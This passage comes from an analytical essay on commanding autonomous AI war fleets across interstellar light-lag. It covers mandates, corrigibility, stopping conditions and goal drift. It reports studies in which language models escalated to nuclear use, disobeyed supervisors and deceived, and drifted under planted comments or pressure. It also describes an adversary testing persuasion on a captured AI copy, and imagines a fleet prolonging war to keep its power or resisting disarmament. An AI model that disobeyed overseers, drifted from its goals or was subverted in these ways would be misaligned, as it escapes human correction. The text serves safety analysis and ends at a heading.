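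Most of the disagreement is about the target. Gwern has in mind a civilisation living on a planet, while Sandberg has in mind one that has mostly moved off its planet. *Colder Wars* itself concedes a lot to the defence, including that a network of telescopes and a massive laser would beat any half-plausible fleet, and that the target might see somebody accelerating a moon in time to respond.

The defender's advantage also depends on distance. Millidge finds that it is strong between galaxies but small between neighbouring stars, where beams are aimed using information that is years old instead of millions of years old and projectiles give less warning. The difference is so large because a target under steady thrust moves four times as far when the delay doubles. In the drift calculation, the slowly accelerating factory moves about a quarter of an AU before a beam arrives from 4.2 light-years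 away, the distance of the nearest star, and about 130 AU before one arrives from 100 light-years away.

Millidge makes a mistake about his intergalactic beam, though correcting it does not save the attacker. He describes lasers a few thousand kilometres wide hitting spots of a few hundred kilometres from 2.5 million light-years away. By the formula given earlier, a spot with a radius of 200 km at that distance needs an array about one AU wide. *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?* points out the error but overcorrects, putting the required width at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ metres, roughly 700 to 7,000 times what its own formula gives.

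An array one AU wide is not absurd for a civilisation that builds shells of machinery around stars, since a shell at the Earth's distance from the Sun would be two AU across. Even the undersized lasers would be terrible weapons. An array 1,000 km wide would spread its light over a spot 29 million km in radius, but if a whole galaxy's lasers pooled the 10³⁵ watts that Millidge assumes, they would still deliver enough energy to blow the Earth apart in about six hours. (With the tight beam it would take about a millisecond. Wiblin says a few microseconds, which does not match the figures he gives.)

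Millidge's conclusion still holds, because the correction makes the attacker's best long-range weapon harder to build and doesn't affect the defender's main protection, which is moving about. The critique reaches the same conclusion, but its objection to assuming an even match is more relevant here. If both sides have equal resources and attacking takes more of them than defending, the defender will naturally win. A reader of Wiblin's transcript asks what would happen if the attacker had a much larger industrial base and sent more projectiles than the defence could handle. Home might have that advantage over a young colony. Millidge expects young civilisations to be very vulnerable to a first strike because their industry sits in a few predictable places.

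Fear of retaliation might still deter a strong attacker. Korhonen lists four conditions for avoiding it: the attacker must identify the important targets, hit them hard enough, permanently destroy the victim's ability to strike back, and face no third party willing to intervene. If each has a 95% chance, the attacker still faces an 18.5% risk of being attacked in return (1 − 0.95⁴). At 90% each, the risk is 34%. The model is pessimistic for the attacker because it assumes that any failure leads to a counterattack, when a factory that survives may have no weapons. But he notes that analysts have thought the prospect of losing ten cities enough to deter the United States or Russia, and a single projectile could do far more damage than that.

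If home built the probe that founded the colony, the colony knows whom to blame for an attack and where they live. *Colder Wars* doubts that deterrence would work in space because the victim might not know this, so its objection doesn't apply here. The colony could also use an idea from the same essay, a hidden fleet that listens for broadcasts from its own system and sets off to retaliate when they stop. Home would have trouble finding such a fleet among the colony's comets. Home's commanders may well live on a planet, which is the easiest target in the war.

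### Early and late strikes

Suppose home sees the colony using one gigawatt in a few factories on one moon, and immediately launches one-tonne kill vehicles at 0.9c. With perfect efficiency, accelerating each one would take as much energy as humanity now uses in about 67 days. When they arrived, the colony would be 21 years older than it looked at launch.

If the colony's energy use doubles every five years, it has reached about 19 gigawatts by then. Scaling down the corrected figure for deflection energy gives about 10¹⁵ joules for each vehicle. If the colony first sees the vehicles 20 AU away, it has 18 minutes before they arrive, enough to generate only about a fiftieth of the energy needed to deflect one. A few projectiles might therefore finish the war, and they would only have to decide which factory to hit and whether anything they detect on the way is a reason to miss deliberately.

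If the colony doubles every year, it will be generating more than two million gigawatts when they arrive. In the same 18 minutes, it could generate enough energy to deflect more than 2,000 of them. It will probably have spread beyond the moon as well, so home would have to send thousands of vehicles that could each find targets missing from home's pictures. These sums are very rough, and a real defence would lose most of its energy as heat, but the contrast is large enough to hold even if the estimates are well off.

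Home therefore has a strong reason to strike early, because the sooner it acts, the smaller the force it needs and the less it has to delegate. But a colony that doubles every year will be about a million times larger than in home's latest observations before any weapon can reach it, so even an immediate strike may need a large force and a lot of delegation.

Home's options are much worse against a mature colony. Beams and projectiles can destroy planets and anything else on a predictable path, but a colony that uses its star's whole output has enough energy to keep its industry moving, watch for projectiles and hide spare factories where they give off little heat. To destroy what was left, home would need the invading, self-building force, which would have wide authority and would be unlikely to win quickly. If defence is that strong, whoever holds a star system can keep it. Forethought's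 *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* argues more generally that the first division of star systems could then last indefinitely. Home might do better to leave such a colony alone.

An early strike also requires home to decide while it knows least about the colony, a drawback that the energy sums leave out. Kill vehicles can do little to correct a mistake, because they can't accept a surrender that takes a month to negotiate, or rescue anyone. The colony may also be hiding its strength. Korhonen suggests that an advanced civilisation might imitate a weaker one to draw out hostile neighbours. A colony that expects an attack could similarly dim its lights and pretend to be a single struggling factory. If home believed it and sent three projectiles, the colony would learn that home was at war with it, and home would not find out what had happened for another ten years.

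## Writing orders for a fleet that cannot ask questions

Suppose the fleet reaches a colony ten light-years from home, and the colony's AI immediately offers to surrender. It claims that it gave up its old goals years ago and that its computers hold two million captive digital people, who will die if the fleet destroys the factories that power them. If the fleet asked home what to do, it would wait 20 years for a reply. Until then, it has to act on its mandate, meaning the goals, limits and stopping conditions that home gave it before launch.

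### Fixed orders and discretion

Home could write a fixed order, such as "destroy every factory in the system". Engineers can test a fixed order thoroughly before launch, and a fleet that breaks one is easy to recognise. But home would have written it before learning about the captives or the offer. A fleet that followed it would kill two million people to remove a danger that may already have passed.

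Exceptions to the fleet's orders are of limited use because the colony can learn them and exploit them. If the fleet must accept any surrender, the colony can surrender, hide a factory in a comet and start again later. An exception for captives is worse, because the colony can copy a digital mind like any other file. If the fleet must spare every site with more than a million minds, the colony has a reason to put more than a million in each factory.

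Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) runs into the same difficulty in peacetime. It proposes that every colonising probe carry a "nightwatchman", an AI that enforces a few fixed rules in the system it settles. The essay concedes that too broad a code could close off moral progress, while rogue actors would find loopholes in one that is too minimal. A colony under attack would have even more reason to look for loopholes in a war fleet's rules, because its survival could depend on finding one.

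Home could instead tell the fleet what the war is for, perhaps "stop the colony from threatening other systems, with as little harm as possible to anyone it holds", and leave the rest to the fleet's judgement. The fleet could then demand the launchers first and the power stations later, question some of the captives separately, and hold its fire while the colony complied. But it would also have to decide what counts as reform and how many deaths are justified to avert a given risk. A fleet whose goals had shifted slightly would decide differently, and it could justify every decision under the same order.

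Most workable mandates would probably combine the two. Home can fix the points on which no discovery at the colony would change its mind, and leave the rest to the fleet. For example, it could forbid the fleet to leave a working launcher in the colony's hands. The fleet could then accept the surrender without working out whether the colony's AI was sincere, since a colony with no launchers can't spread for the time being. But if the colony refuses to give up its launchers and threatens to kill the captives, the fleet has to weigh their lives against the danger to other systems, which no general rule about launchers can settle.

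### Agents that ask and agents that share the goal

To use discretion, the fleet needs some idea of what home wants. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, compares two ways to provide this in an institution run by AI systems.

In one design, a central interpreter works out what the institution's goals mean in each situation, and every other AI system tries to follow the interpreter's intent. In the other, each system holds the goals itself, and supervisors check that its version of them stays close to the original.

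The paper leans towards the interpreter when the goals are complicated. The institution can put a lot of effort into getting one interpretation right. Supervisors can also check separately whether a system predicts the interpreter's answers well and whether it is motivated to follow them, which are simpler questions. A system that meets something new will ask the interpreter. If the goals are unclear, the interpreter can make a judgement that every system follows, whereas systems with separate copies of the goals might diverge and fight. The main drawback is that everything depends on the interpreter, though the institution could use several and settle their disagreements first.

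Much of this advantage depends on quick answers, and the paper's preference applies only as far as communication delays allow. A fleet ten light-years away can ask the interpreter about the surrender, but the reply will come far too late to use, so the fleet would have to predict the answer and act on that. People at home could test the fleet's predictions before launch, but only on questions they had thought of.

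For distant colonies, the paper relies on shared goals. It argues that expeditions with stable values could stay true to the original without any contact and, if they ever met, could settle their differences by a procedure fixed in advance. The argument depends on those values being stable, which the next section discusses.

Home could also send a copy of the interpreter with the fleet. The paper suggests storing a goal as one or more minds that an institution can start afresh whenever it needs a ruling. A newly started copy would have spent no time fighting, so it would have had little chance to drift. It could rule on the surrender within hours, but it would know nothing about the war at first, so somebody would have to brief it.

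A fleet that briefs the judge has a lot of influence over the ruling. Suppose a fresh judge has a 5% chance of approving an attack on the captives' computers. A fleet that wants approval could start 50 judges, brief each one slightly differently, and have a 92% chance that at least one says yes. Home would need to fix the number of hearings in advance and give the judge its own telescopes, for the same reason a human command post would need them.

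To counter a slanted briefing, the paper proposes waking many copies, giving them the evidence in different orders and letting them argue. If nine judges each have a 10% chance of error and their errors are independent, a majority will be wrong less than once in a thousand cases, but copies of one mind tend to make the same mistakes.

Present language models show both kinds of error. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) put 9,514 prompts about nuclear policy to eight models, five times each, changing only the order of the possible answers. In the prompts about crises, a model gave the same answer all five times in 43% of cases. For DeepSeek, 78% of the answers that threatened or used nuclear weapons came from prompts on which it also gave non-nuclear answers, so voting would probably have removed many of them. Gemini was the most consistent model,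 but it also chose nuclear use most often, and voting can't correct an error that nearly every copy makes.

Judges of different designs would share fewer mistakes. Forethought's nightwatchman essay cautions against varied designs, because each new design adds another chance of a flaw and one flawed nightwatchman could let a star system go rogue. That objection is weaker for a panel, where a flawed judge still has to persuade a majority.

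The fleet's copy of the interpreter may also come to disagree with the one that stayed at home. By the time a fleet flying at half the speed of light arrives, the home interpreter has had 20 more years of argument and news, and it might reject an attack that the copy approves. The mandate has to settle before launch whose decision counts, and any answer either makes the fleet wait for word from home or lets the copy make the final decision.

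### Corrigibility without contact

A corrigible fleet accepts correction, but at ten light-years there is usually nobody to correct it, so it has to guess what people at home would say and obey that guess. Even a fleet fully willing to be corrected could guess wrong, because the people who launched it in a panic may since have come to regret the war.

Safety rules for today's AI agents usually assume that someone can answer their questions. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a framework that generates safety tests for AI agents, counts an agent as unsafe if it treats silence or ambiguous authorisation as consent. A safe agent prepares a plan, asks for confirmation and waits. This is sensible in an office, but for a fleet, waiting 20 years for confirmation is itself a major decision. The colony could also cause that delay by jamming the radio.

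Allowing a fleet to quit creates a similar problem. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) tested 12 models on 144 high-stakes scenarios and found that they were substantially safer when instructed to quit if a task looked too risky or unclear. But quitting is more dangerous for a fleet than for an office agent, because it leaves armed ships beside an enemy that is still growing. The fleet's mandate would have to describe a safe way to stop, such as retreating to the edge of the system and shooting only at departing probes.

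The fleet also has to recognise forged orders, since the colony's easiest defence would be to send a message telling the fleet to turn back. The usual protection is a digital signature. Home signs each order with a secret key, and the fleet carries a matching public key that can check signatures but can't produce them. Capturing a ship therefore wouldn't let the colony sign orders, but the signature scheme would have to withstand attacks by the colony's computers for decades. No computer can work out secret one-time codes, but a colony that captures a ship can read the codes on board and use them to deceive any other ship that shares them. Home could require both a signature and a code, so that a forger would have to break the signature scheme and capture a ship.

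The fleet can also use light-lag to detect forged messages. If it flew at half the speed of light, no reply to the first report it sends from the colony can arrive before year 40. A message that arrives in year 25 and accepts the exact terms the colony offered when the fleet arrived is forged, even if its signature appears valid.

Too much suspicion is also dangerous. The Japanese lieutenant Hiroo Onoda went to the Philippine island of Lubang in December 1944 with orders not to surrender. He dismissed leaflets announcing the end of the war as enemy tricks and kept fighting until March 1974, when his former commander flew out and relieved him of duty in person. Onoda was loyal and his orders were clear, but people on the island kept dying for almost 29 years after the war ended. No commander could reach a distant fleet in time to relieve it in person, as Onoda's did.

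Genuine orders can cause trouble too, because any sent after the recall window closes will reach the fleet after it has arrived at the colony. Suppose a new government at home cancels the war in year 12. Its order reaches the colony in year 22, two years after the fleet accepted the surrender and began freeing the captives. When the government sent the order, it had only seen the colony as it was in year 2. A corrigible fleet would obey and abandon the captives. A fleet might be right to ignore the order because it knew better, but a fleet with altered goals would give the same reason for disobeying.

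The fleet may also have to decide whose orders count. If a faction seizes power at home and captures the keys, its orders will carry valid signatures, and a fleet that obeys whoever holds the keys will serve the faction. The fleet could instead obey only governments it considers legitimate, but then it could escape any order by finding fault with the people who sent it. Forethought's nightwatchman essay proposes that its AIs accept new rules from "legitimate authorities", for instance after a vote by everyone, but leaves mostly open who those authorities are.

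Home could divide the keys among seven institutions and require five signatures for any order, which would make a coup harder to exploit. But if three of the institutions no longer exist after 50 years, the remaining four cannot recall the fleet. Home might therefore require two signatures to halt the fleet and five to widen the war. A saboteur would then need only two keys to stop the fleet, and a halt is a serious setback if the colony is doubling every year.

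### What happened when human commanders were out of reach

Governments had to work with slow messages for most of history. The Space Review's *Astropolitics and the post-Earth economy* points out that merchants, rulers and churches had to allow for commands that arrived after circumstances had changed.

The most famous case is the Battle of New Orleans. British and American negotiators signed a peace treaty in Ghent on 24 December 1814. On 8 January 1815, a British army attacked the American lines outside New Orleans and suffered about 2,000 casualties. The treaty did not reach Washington until 14 February.

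A faster ship might not have prevented the battle, though popular accounts suggest it would have. The treaty ended hostilities only after both governments had ratified it, which the United States did on 16 February. In October, Lord Bathurst, the British war secretary, had also told the army's commander that if he heard of a treaty, he should keep fighting until an authorised person brought official news that the president had ratified it. This was a careful fixed order with a rule for authentication, and it would have kept the army fighting even if news of the signing had arrived in time.

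The East India Company shows what can happen when an order leaves room for judgement. A letter between London and India commonly took around six months by sail, so getting a reply took about a year. In 1784 Parliament barred the company's governor-general from starting a war without express orders from London, unless an enemy had begun hostilities or was preparing them. Richard Wellesley, governor-general from 1798, decided in India whether an enemy was preparing for war. He fought Mysore in 1799 and the Marathas from 1803, and greatly enlarged the company's territory. London replaced him in 1805 but kept most of the land.

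The British "letters of last resort" come closer to the fleet's position. Each new prime minister writes by hand to the commanders of the country's four ballistic-missile submarines, who may open the letter only if an attack appears to have destroyed the government. The letters are secret, but the options reportedly include retaliating, holding fire, joining an ally's navy and leaving the decision to the commander. Commanders reportedly check whether BBC Radio 4 is on the air as one sign of whether Britain still exists. Silence is evidence because the station is normally broadcasting. A distant fleet could monitor regular broadcasts from home in the same way, but it would learn of a disaster ten years late. No commander has ever had to open a letter, so nobody knows how well they work.

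Kevin Kohler estimates that empires held together with communication delays of up to about three months. The blog post *Planetary Unity and Galactic Empires* puts the farthest reach of any empire at about 110 days' journey from its capital, or 7% of the time light takes to reach the nearest star. Both figures look low. Spain ruled the Philippines for more than 300 years, and for much of that time a letter from Madrid took a year or more to reach Manila. Still, even a two-year delay is less than half the time a message from home would take to reach the nearest star.

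Spain and the East India Company also had means of controlling their officials that home would lack with a fleet. The officials had families, estates and reputations in Europe. After Warren Hastings, an earlier governor-general, returned to Britain, Parliament put him on trial for seven years before acquitting him. Colonial governors also needed soldiers and ships from home, and they eventually retired or died. A fleet that builds its own ships needs nothing from home and can outlast the government that sent it.

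Engineers could watch the fleet's AI handle a thousand simulated crises before giving it command, an advantage Parliament didn't have when it sent Wellesley to India. AI commanders also needn't be motivated by money or glory, which tempted many of the company's men. Good conduct in a rehearsal may not predict good conduct at the colony, but there is already some evidence about how AI systems behave in simulated wars.

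### Language models in simulated wars

In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), three language models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. On each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do, then chose an action without seeing the other's choice. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Over 21 games, Claude Sonnet 4 used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of those it played, Gemini 3 Flash in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war was rare, and only Gemini chose it deliberately.

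No model ever chose any of the eight concessions on the list, which ranged from a minimal one to surrender, even when it was losing badly. The most accommodating action the models took was a return to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of their choices. Payne suggests that training may have made escalation easier to learn than capitulation, or that the models treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The game may also have partly contributed, since every match ended with a winner and a loser. But a mandate that defines victory and defeat would put the fleet in much the same position. If the colony's AI reasoned this way too, its offer to surrender would be more likely to be a trick.

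Jensen and colleagues, who asked models single questions about crises, found far less nuclear use than Payne did. The models chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2% of answers, and either to threaten or to use them in 8% to 23%, depending on the model. The two results differ less than they seem to, because Payne counts games and Jensen and colleagues count answers. If a commander has a 2% chance of using its worst weapon at each decision, and the decisions are independent, it has an 87% chance of using it at least once in 100 decisions, and a fleet at war would make far more than 100.

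Wording also affected the answers. In some prompts, Jensen and colleagues included sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and raised the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike. These additions raised nuclear choices by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT and 4.1 for GLM, but did not significantly change the other five models' choices. Home would find it hard to leave such sentences out of the mandate, since a threat to its survival may be the reason for the war.

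Careful wording can also reduce escalation. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) had a small model, Mistral-7B, play eight nations over 14 simulated days. Adding a short request to its roughly 1,800 words of instructions, asking it to privately consider how to de-escalate before acting, cut its average escalation score by 57%. Giving it a summary of research on escalation cut the score by only 8%. The experiment didn't measure whether the nations still achieved their aims, which matters because a fleet could avoid escalation completely by letting the colony win. The result also comes from ten runs of one model.

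Their game was based on a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues, in which all five models tested were prone to sudden escalation. *What if LLMs Have Different World Views* (Xue, Jin and colleagues, 2024) came closer to the fleet's situation. It simulated civilisations whose messages took more rounds to arrive the farther apart they were, so none could be sure whether a neighbour was still friendly. A second AI checked each civilisation's decisions, and after three rejections in a row the civilisation kept its previous policy. A fleet could likewise return to its standing orders when its judges rejected every new plan. However, the simulated delays were between rivals, while the fleet's delay is between a commander and its own force.

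The most worrying result for anyone writing a mandate is that models may disobey it. In *Nuclear Deployed*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) ran 14,400 simulations with 12 models and found that models could take catastrophic actions and deceive others without being told to. Some launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's commands, and better reasoning did not remove the risk. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) concludes from work of this kind that nobody can yet verify whether an advanced model will escalate catastrophically in military use.

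Newer models have replaced many of those in these studies, and home would presumably train its fleet for the job instead of using a commercial chatbot. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how often a real fleet would go too far. The effects of wording are more useful, because they suggest that home should test many versions of an order before choosing one.

### Telling the fleet when to stop

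A mandate has to specify how the war ends as well as how it starts. It can define victory, set a time limit, restrict how much the fleet may build, or order the fleet to disarm afterwards. Each of these can fail if the fleet's goals change or the colony learns the rule, perhaps from a captured ship.

Home might define victory as the destruction of every factory that could build a probe. To confirm this, the fleet would have to search the whole system. The Sun's asteroid belt alone contains more than a million bodies over a kilometre across, and 100 inspectors that each checked one a day would need more than 27 years. A fleet that had come to value its own power could put off declaring victory by continuing to search. If the colony knew the definition, it could stay just outside it by storing the parts for a probe factory in ten separate places.

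A time limit keeps the fleet from searching forever. But if the fleet must stop after 30 years, a colony that knows this only has to hide a working seed factory for that long. A fleet whose goals have changed can also ignore the limit.

Deadlines may also make war more likely. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had language models play a game in which each side could attack or do nothing in every round, and any attack ended the game. Attacking a passive opponent gave the best result, and mutual peace was better than mutual attack. When the players didn't know how long the game would last, 65% of games ended in war. When they knew it would last ten rounds, every game did. The models were following a well-known argument that starts from the last round. No rounds follow round ten, so neither side has a reason to hold back and both should attack. If war in round ten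 is certain, there is no reason to keep the peace in round nine, and so on back to the first round.

Payne saw a similar change in GPT-5.2, which used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. The deadlines came with different crisis stories, so Payne can't completely separate the two effects. Even so, if the mandate treats an unfinished war as a defeat, a fleet that is losing in year 29 has a strong reason to use everything it has left.

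Home could hide the date, even from the fleet, by having a device end the campaign at random with a 5% chance each year. The colony couldn't count down to it, and no year would be the obvious time for a last desperate attack. The campaign would last 20 years on average, but there would be a 5% chance that it ended in the first year, with the captives still in the colony's computers.

Talking with the colony may also help avoid war. In Chupilkin's game, letting the players exchange public messages cut the share of games that ended in war from 65% to 42.5%, even though the messages were not binding. A mandate that forbids all contact with the colony, to protect the fleet from persuasion, would give up that benefit.

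A limit on how much the fleet can build is meant to stop it from becoming a second colony. But if home allows 1,000 ships and the colony finds out, the colony needs only enough defences to beat that many, which may take few resources if conditions favour the defender. If home instead lets the fleet grow to twice the colony's strength, the fleet can keep growing for as long as the colony does, so a fleet that wanted to expand would have a reason not to destroy the colony.

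Engineers could build a limit on copying into each factory, such as a counter that allows only ten generations. If the number of factories doubled with each generation, one factory could become at most 1,024. The counter would stop accidental growth, but a fleet capable of designing weapons could also design a factory without a counter.

Disarmament is the hardest order to enforce, because the fleet would be strongest just when home wanted it to give up its weapons. With the colony beaten, no other force within light-years could make the fleet obey. Even if the fleet were loyal, a colony that knew it would scrap its weapons after victory could pretend to be defeated, then restart its hidden factories once the weapons were gone. By the time home had seen this and sent a second fleet, the colony would have had decades to rebuild. Leaving a few armed guards behind would address this danger,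 but the fleet would not have fully disarmed.

Forethought's nightwatchman essay suggests a better shutdown condition for the AIs it proposes. They could switch themselves off once the expansion of the universe had carried the galaxies too far apart for a disaster in one to reach the others. Nobody can fake that condition or bring it forward. A war around a single star has no equivalent, and we could hardly ask a fleet to stand guard for billions of years.

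Home might do better to make the fleet depend on parts it can't make, such as computer chips, and send only enough for 50 years. The fleet would wear out whether or not its goals had changed. But a colony that knew about this limit could try to outlast the fleet. And since a self-sustaining colony must already make its own chips, a fleet that wanted to survive would only have to capture the factory instead of destroying it.

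## Keeping the fleet's goals from changing

Every order in the mandate depends on the AI having the same goals when it reaches the colony as when it left home. The voyage and the war may together last decades, and the fleet's goals could change in that time in five main ways. Errors could appear in the AI's copies, the AI could learn something that shifts its goals, more aggressive copies could outnumber the rest, the colony could deliberately influence the AI, and the war could give the AI habits that persist after they are no longer needed.

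### Copying errors

The fleet stores its AI's goals as data, and radiation or worn-out hardware can flip a bit from 0 to 1. The simplest protection is to keep three copies and trust the majority. Suppose each copy of a bit has an independent chance p of being wrong. The majority is wrong if exactly two copies fail, which has a probability of 3p²(1 − p), or if all three do, which has a probability of p³. The total is

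3p² − 2p³.

If p is one in a million, the majority is wrong about three times in a trillion.

That may still not be enough, because an AI contains so many bits. If it has 10¹⁵ (125 terabytes), a single copy would have about a billion errors and a majority of three would have about 3,000. With five copies, three have to get the same bit wrong, which has a probability of about 10p³, so the expected number of errors falls to 0.01. The fleet also has to compare and repair its copies often. If it waited a thousand times longer between repairs, p would rise to about one in a thousand, and a majority of three would get about three bits in a million wrong.

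Error-correcting codes do the same job with less storage. A Hamming code adds three check bits to every four bits of data, and the pattern of failed checks shows which bit to flip back. It can repair any single error in the block with 75% extra storage, while keeping three copies takes 200%. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* explains that, for long messages, a good code can make the chance of error arbitrarily small with a fixed multiple of the storage. Computers can protect calculations too, by running each step on several pieces of hardware and passing on the most common answer. The number of duplicates needed grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so going from a million steps to a trillion only doubles it.

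These calculations all assume that errors are independent. If a meteoroid hits the computer that holds all three copies, the vote is useless. A fleet can guard against this by keeping its copies on different ships, but that won't help if its factory has put the same faulty memory chip in every ship.

New factories can also inherit worn tools from old ones. *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?* (2016) argues that self-replicating probes would get worse with each generation until they stopped working. It accepts that engineers could prevent this, but thinks they would have no reason to pay for such accurate copying. Home does have a reason, because an error might leave a warship working perfectly with a different goal. (An error that only breaks the ship is a much smaller problem.)

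Ellery would combine several layers of error correction with a limit on the number of generations. The limit should work well here because copying errors are random, though it couldn't stop a fleet that deliberately tried to get around it. Home can come closer to blocking this route to changed goals than any of the other four.

### Learning

Error correction makes sure the fleet runs its program correctly, but the fleet's goals could still change as it learns, and it has to learn about the colony to fight it. Human values seem to be spread across many habits and intuitions, and Forethought warns that an AI's might be too. If so, almost any lesson could shift them slightly, and home couldn't protect them by locking a separate file and letting the rest of the AI learn freely.

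Even a mandate stored in a separate file has to use concepts, and learning can change what those concepts mean to the fleet. Suppose the mandate tells the fleet to spare "people". At the colony, the fleet finds 10,000 copies of one digital mind, a mind that runs for one second a year, and a group of minds that have merged. Deciding how many people these are changes what the order means, even though the file itself stays the same.

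Today's AI agents already show a simple form of this problem. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that could rewrite their own instructions, memory or tools after each task, while the underlying model stayed the same. Working as personal assistants with access to a fictional user's email, calendar and finances, each agent did five ordinary tasks, learned from the feedback, and then took five safety tests. An otherwise identical agent that couldn't rewrite anything took the same tests. The agents that learned completed 47% of the test tasks, compared with 36% for those that couldn't rewrite anything. However, they failed 43.9% of the tests on safety grounds, while the other agents failed none on those grounds.

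That contrast is exaggerated, because the researchers searched for cases in which the learner failed and the twin didn't. Across every version of the tasks they tried, the learners failed 32% of the time and the twins 24%. The smaller gap is still worrying, because nobody was attacking the agents. One agent had written itself a tool that removed private details only on request. A warship that found no captives at its first 50 targets might similarly write a faster targeting routine that doesn't check for them.

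A long war also produces more records than an AI can keep in mind, so it has to work from summaries. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) took long tasks that agents had completed, replaced part of the agent's history with a summary, and let the agent carry on. The agent got 68.5% of the tasks right when Claude Opus 5, the best of twelve models, wrote the summaries, and the average was 56.7%. The test measured lost information, not changed goals, but a summary that dropped "while its launchers still work" from an order to attack would change the order.

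The fleet can keep the full records, reread the mandate word for word, and regularly reset its AI to the version that left home. Rereading helps only if the AI still understands the words as people at home did. Resetting removes the effects of experience, including what the fleet has learned about fighting the colony. If the fleet keeps those lessons instead, the tests done at home before launch gradually stop applying. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent that retains information is a different system from one week to the next, even if nobody has deliberately changed it.

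### Selection among the fleet's copies

In a fleet that builds copies of itself, the overall mix of goals can change even if no individual ship's goals do. This happens if the ships differ in their goals and some kinds multiply faster than others.

Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, applied this idea to space colonies. If colonists have different values and are free to act on them, then given enough time the frontier will belong to those who spread as fast as they can sustain, because anyone who stops to do something else falls behind. *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* argues more generally that the most powerful civilisations or AIs will tend to be those whose values most favour grabbing territory.

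The longer the war lasts, the more this matters to a fleet. Suppose one factory in a million has a fault that makes its line multiply faster. If the normal factories double once a year and the faulty line doubles 1.1 times, the faulty line needs about 200 years to catch up. If it skips its safety checks and doubles twice a year, it needs only about 20. Loyal factories can also copy themselves at full speed when the mandate calls for it, so the faulty line gains only where home has told the fleet to hold back. But many of the mandate's limits exist to restrain the fleet.

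Selection in battle can change a fleet much faster than selection during growth. Suppose that 90% of the ships confirm each target before firing and 10% shoot first, and that each battle destroys half of the careful ships and a fifth of the others. If the fleet replaces its losses by copying the survivors, the ships that shoot first make up 54% of the fleet after five battles and 92% after ten. The colony can cause this shift without persuading any ship to change its goals, as long as it keeps destroying careful ships at a higher rate.

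Home can weaken this effect by requiring the fleet to build every new ship from the original designs in the original proportions. In the same example, the ships that shoot first then make up at most about 22% of the fleet. But the replacements lack the survivors' experience, and they may lose more and more often against a colony that learns from each battle.

War also makes mutations that cause probes to consume each other more dangerous. *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes* (2022) considers probes that use the same mechanism to recognise their own kind and to find material to consume. A single mutation could affect both, so that a probe begins to feed on the others. A fleet that salvages enemy factories for metal would regularly have to distinguish enemy machines from its own, and a slight error could lead a ship to treat its neighbours as raw material.

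Loyal ships could hunt the mutants, but existing models aren't encouraging about how that would end. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* notes that hunters barely slow a population unless they kill almost as fast as it reproduces. Where hunters and prey coexist, their numbers can rise and fall in cycles, and Ellery gives a formula for the length of a cycle:

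T = 2π√(τ₁τ₂),

where τ₁ and τ₂ are the characteristic replication times of the two sides. If both are two years, the numbers rise and fall about every 13 years and neither side dies out. These models treat probes like foxes and rabbits, though, and a fleet that can plan a campaign should do better than foxes. It would do better still to catch the first mutant before it has built anything.

### Influence from the colony

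The colony will probably try to change the fleet's goals. It can argue with the fleet, feed it false evidence, or plant instructions in captured equipment.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured how well language models keep to a goal under pressure. Each model ran a simulated investment fund for 30 quarters with orders either to maximise profit or to minimise carbon emissions. It then received emails from unhappy investors, news of successful rivals and distracting technical questions, and if it began to drift from its goal, articles praising its new strategy. Nobody directly told it to change its goal. The researchers scored drift from 0 to 1 by how far the model's investments in stocks that suited its goal fell below those of a model under no pressure.

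All four models drifted. With a plain statement of the goal, scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was to cut emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 when it was profit. Adding a reminder that this was the model's "one and only goal" removed nearly all of the drift. A follow-up paper, *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026), repeated the profit test with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found almost no drift over 30 quarters.

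*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether comments planted in code could get AI models to break a standing rule. Three models each did 12 programming tasks in a row, with comments that argued against the rule. In one test, the rule put speed ahead of security and the comments warned about security. GPT-5 mini's violations rose with each task, and by the ninth it was breaking the rule every time. When the rule favoured security and the comments argued for speed, its violations hardly rose. The other two models mostly kept to both rules in that test, but one of them, Grok Code Fast 1, broke a rule protecting users' privacy in another test when the comments argued against it.

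The pressure mostly worked when it appealed to the model's existing values. Arike and colleagues also noticed that messages appealing to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty caused more drift than blunt demands. A clever colony would therefore tell the fleet that its next target, supposedly a factory, is a hospital, rather than ask it to betray home. A fleet with decent values is easier to sway this way than a callous one, and home can't simply make it ignore such claims, because some of them may be true.

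The fleet can limit its exposure to the colony's arguments by accepting messages only in a fixed format, such as a list of launchers and their positions, and by resetting any AI that has talked with the colony. Neither measure helps much once the colony captures a ship with a working copy of the fleet's AI. The colony can then test arguments on the copy in private, restarting it after each failure. If one argument in a million works, three million attempts give a 95% chance of finding one. The colony can broadcast that argument to every ship with the same AI, and resetting those AIs won't protect them because the reset version has the same weakness.

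### Habits of war

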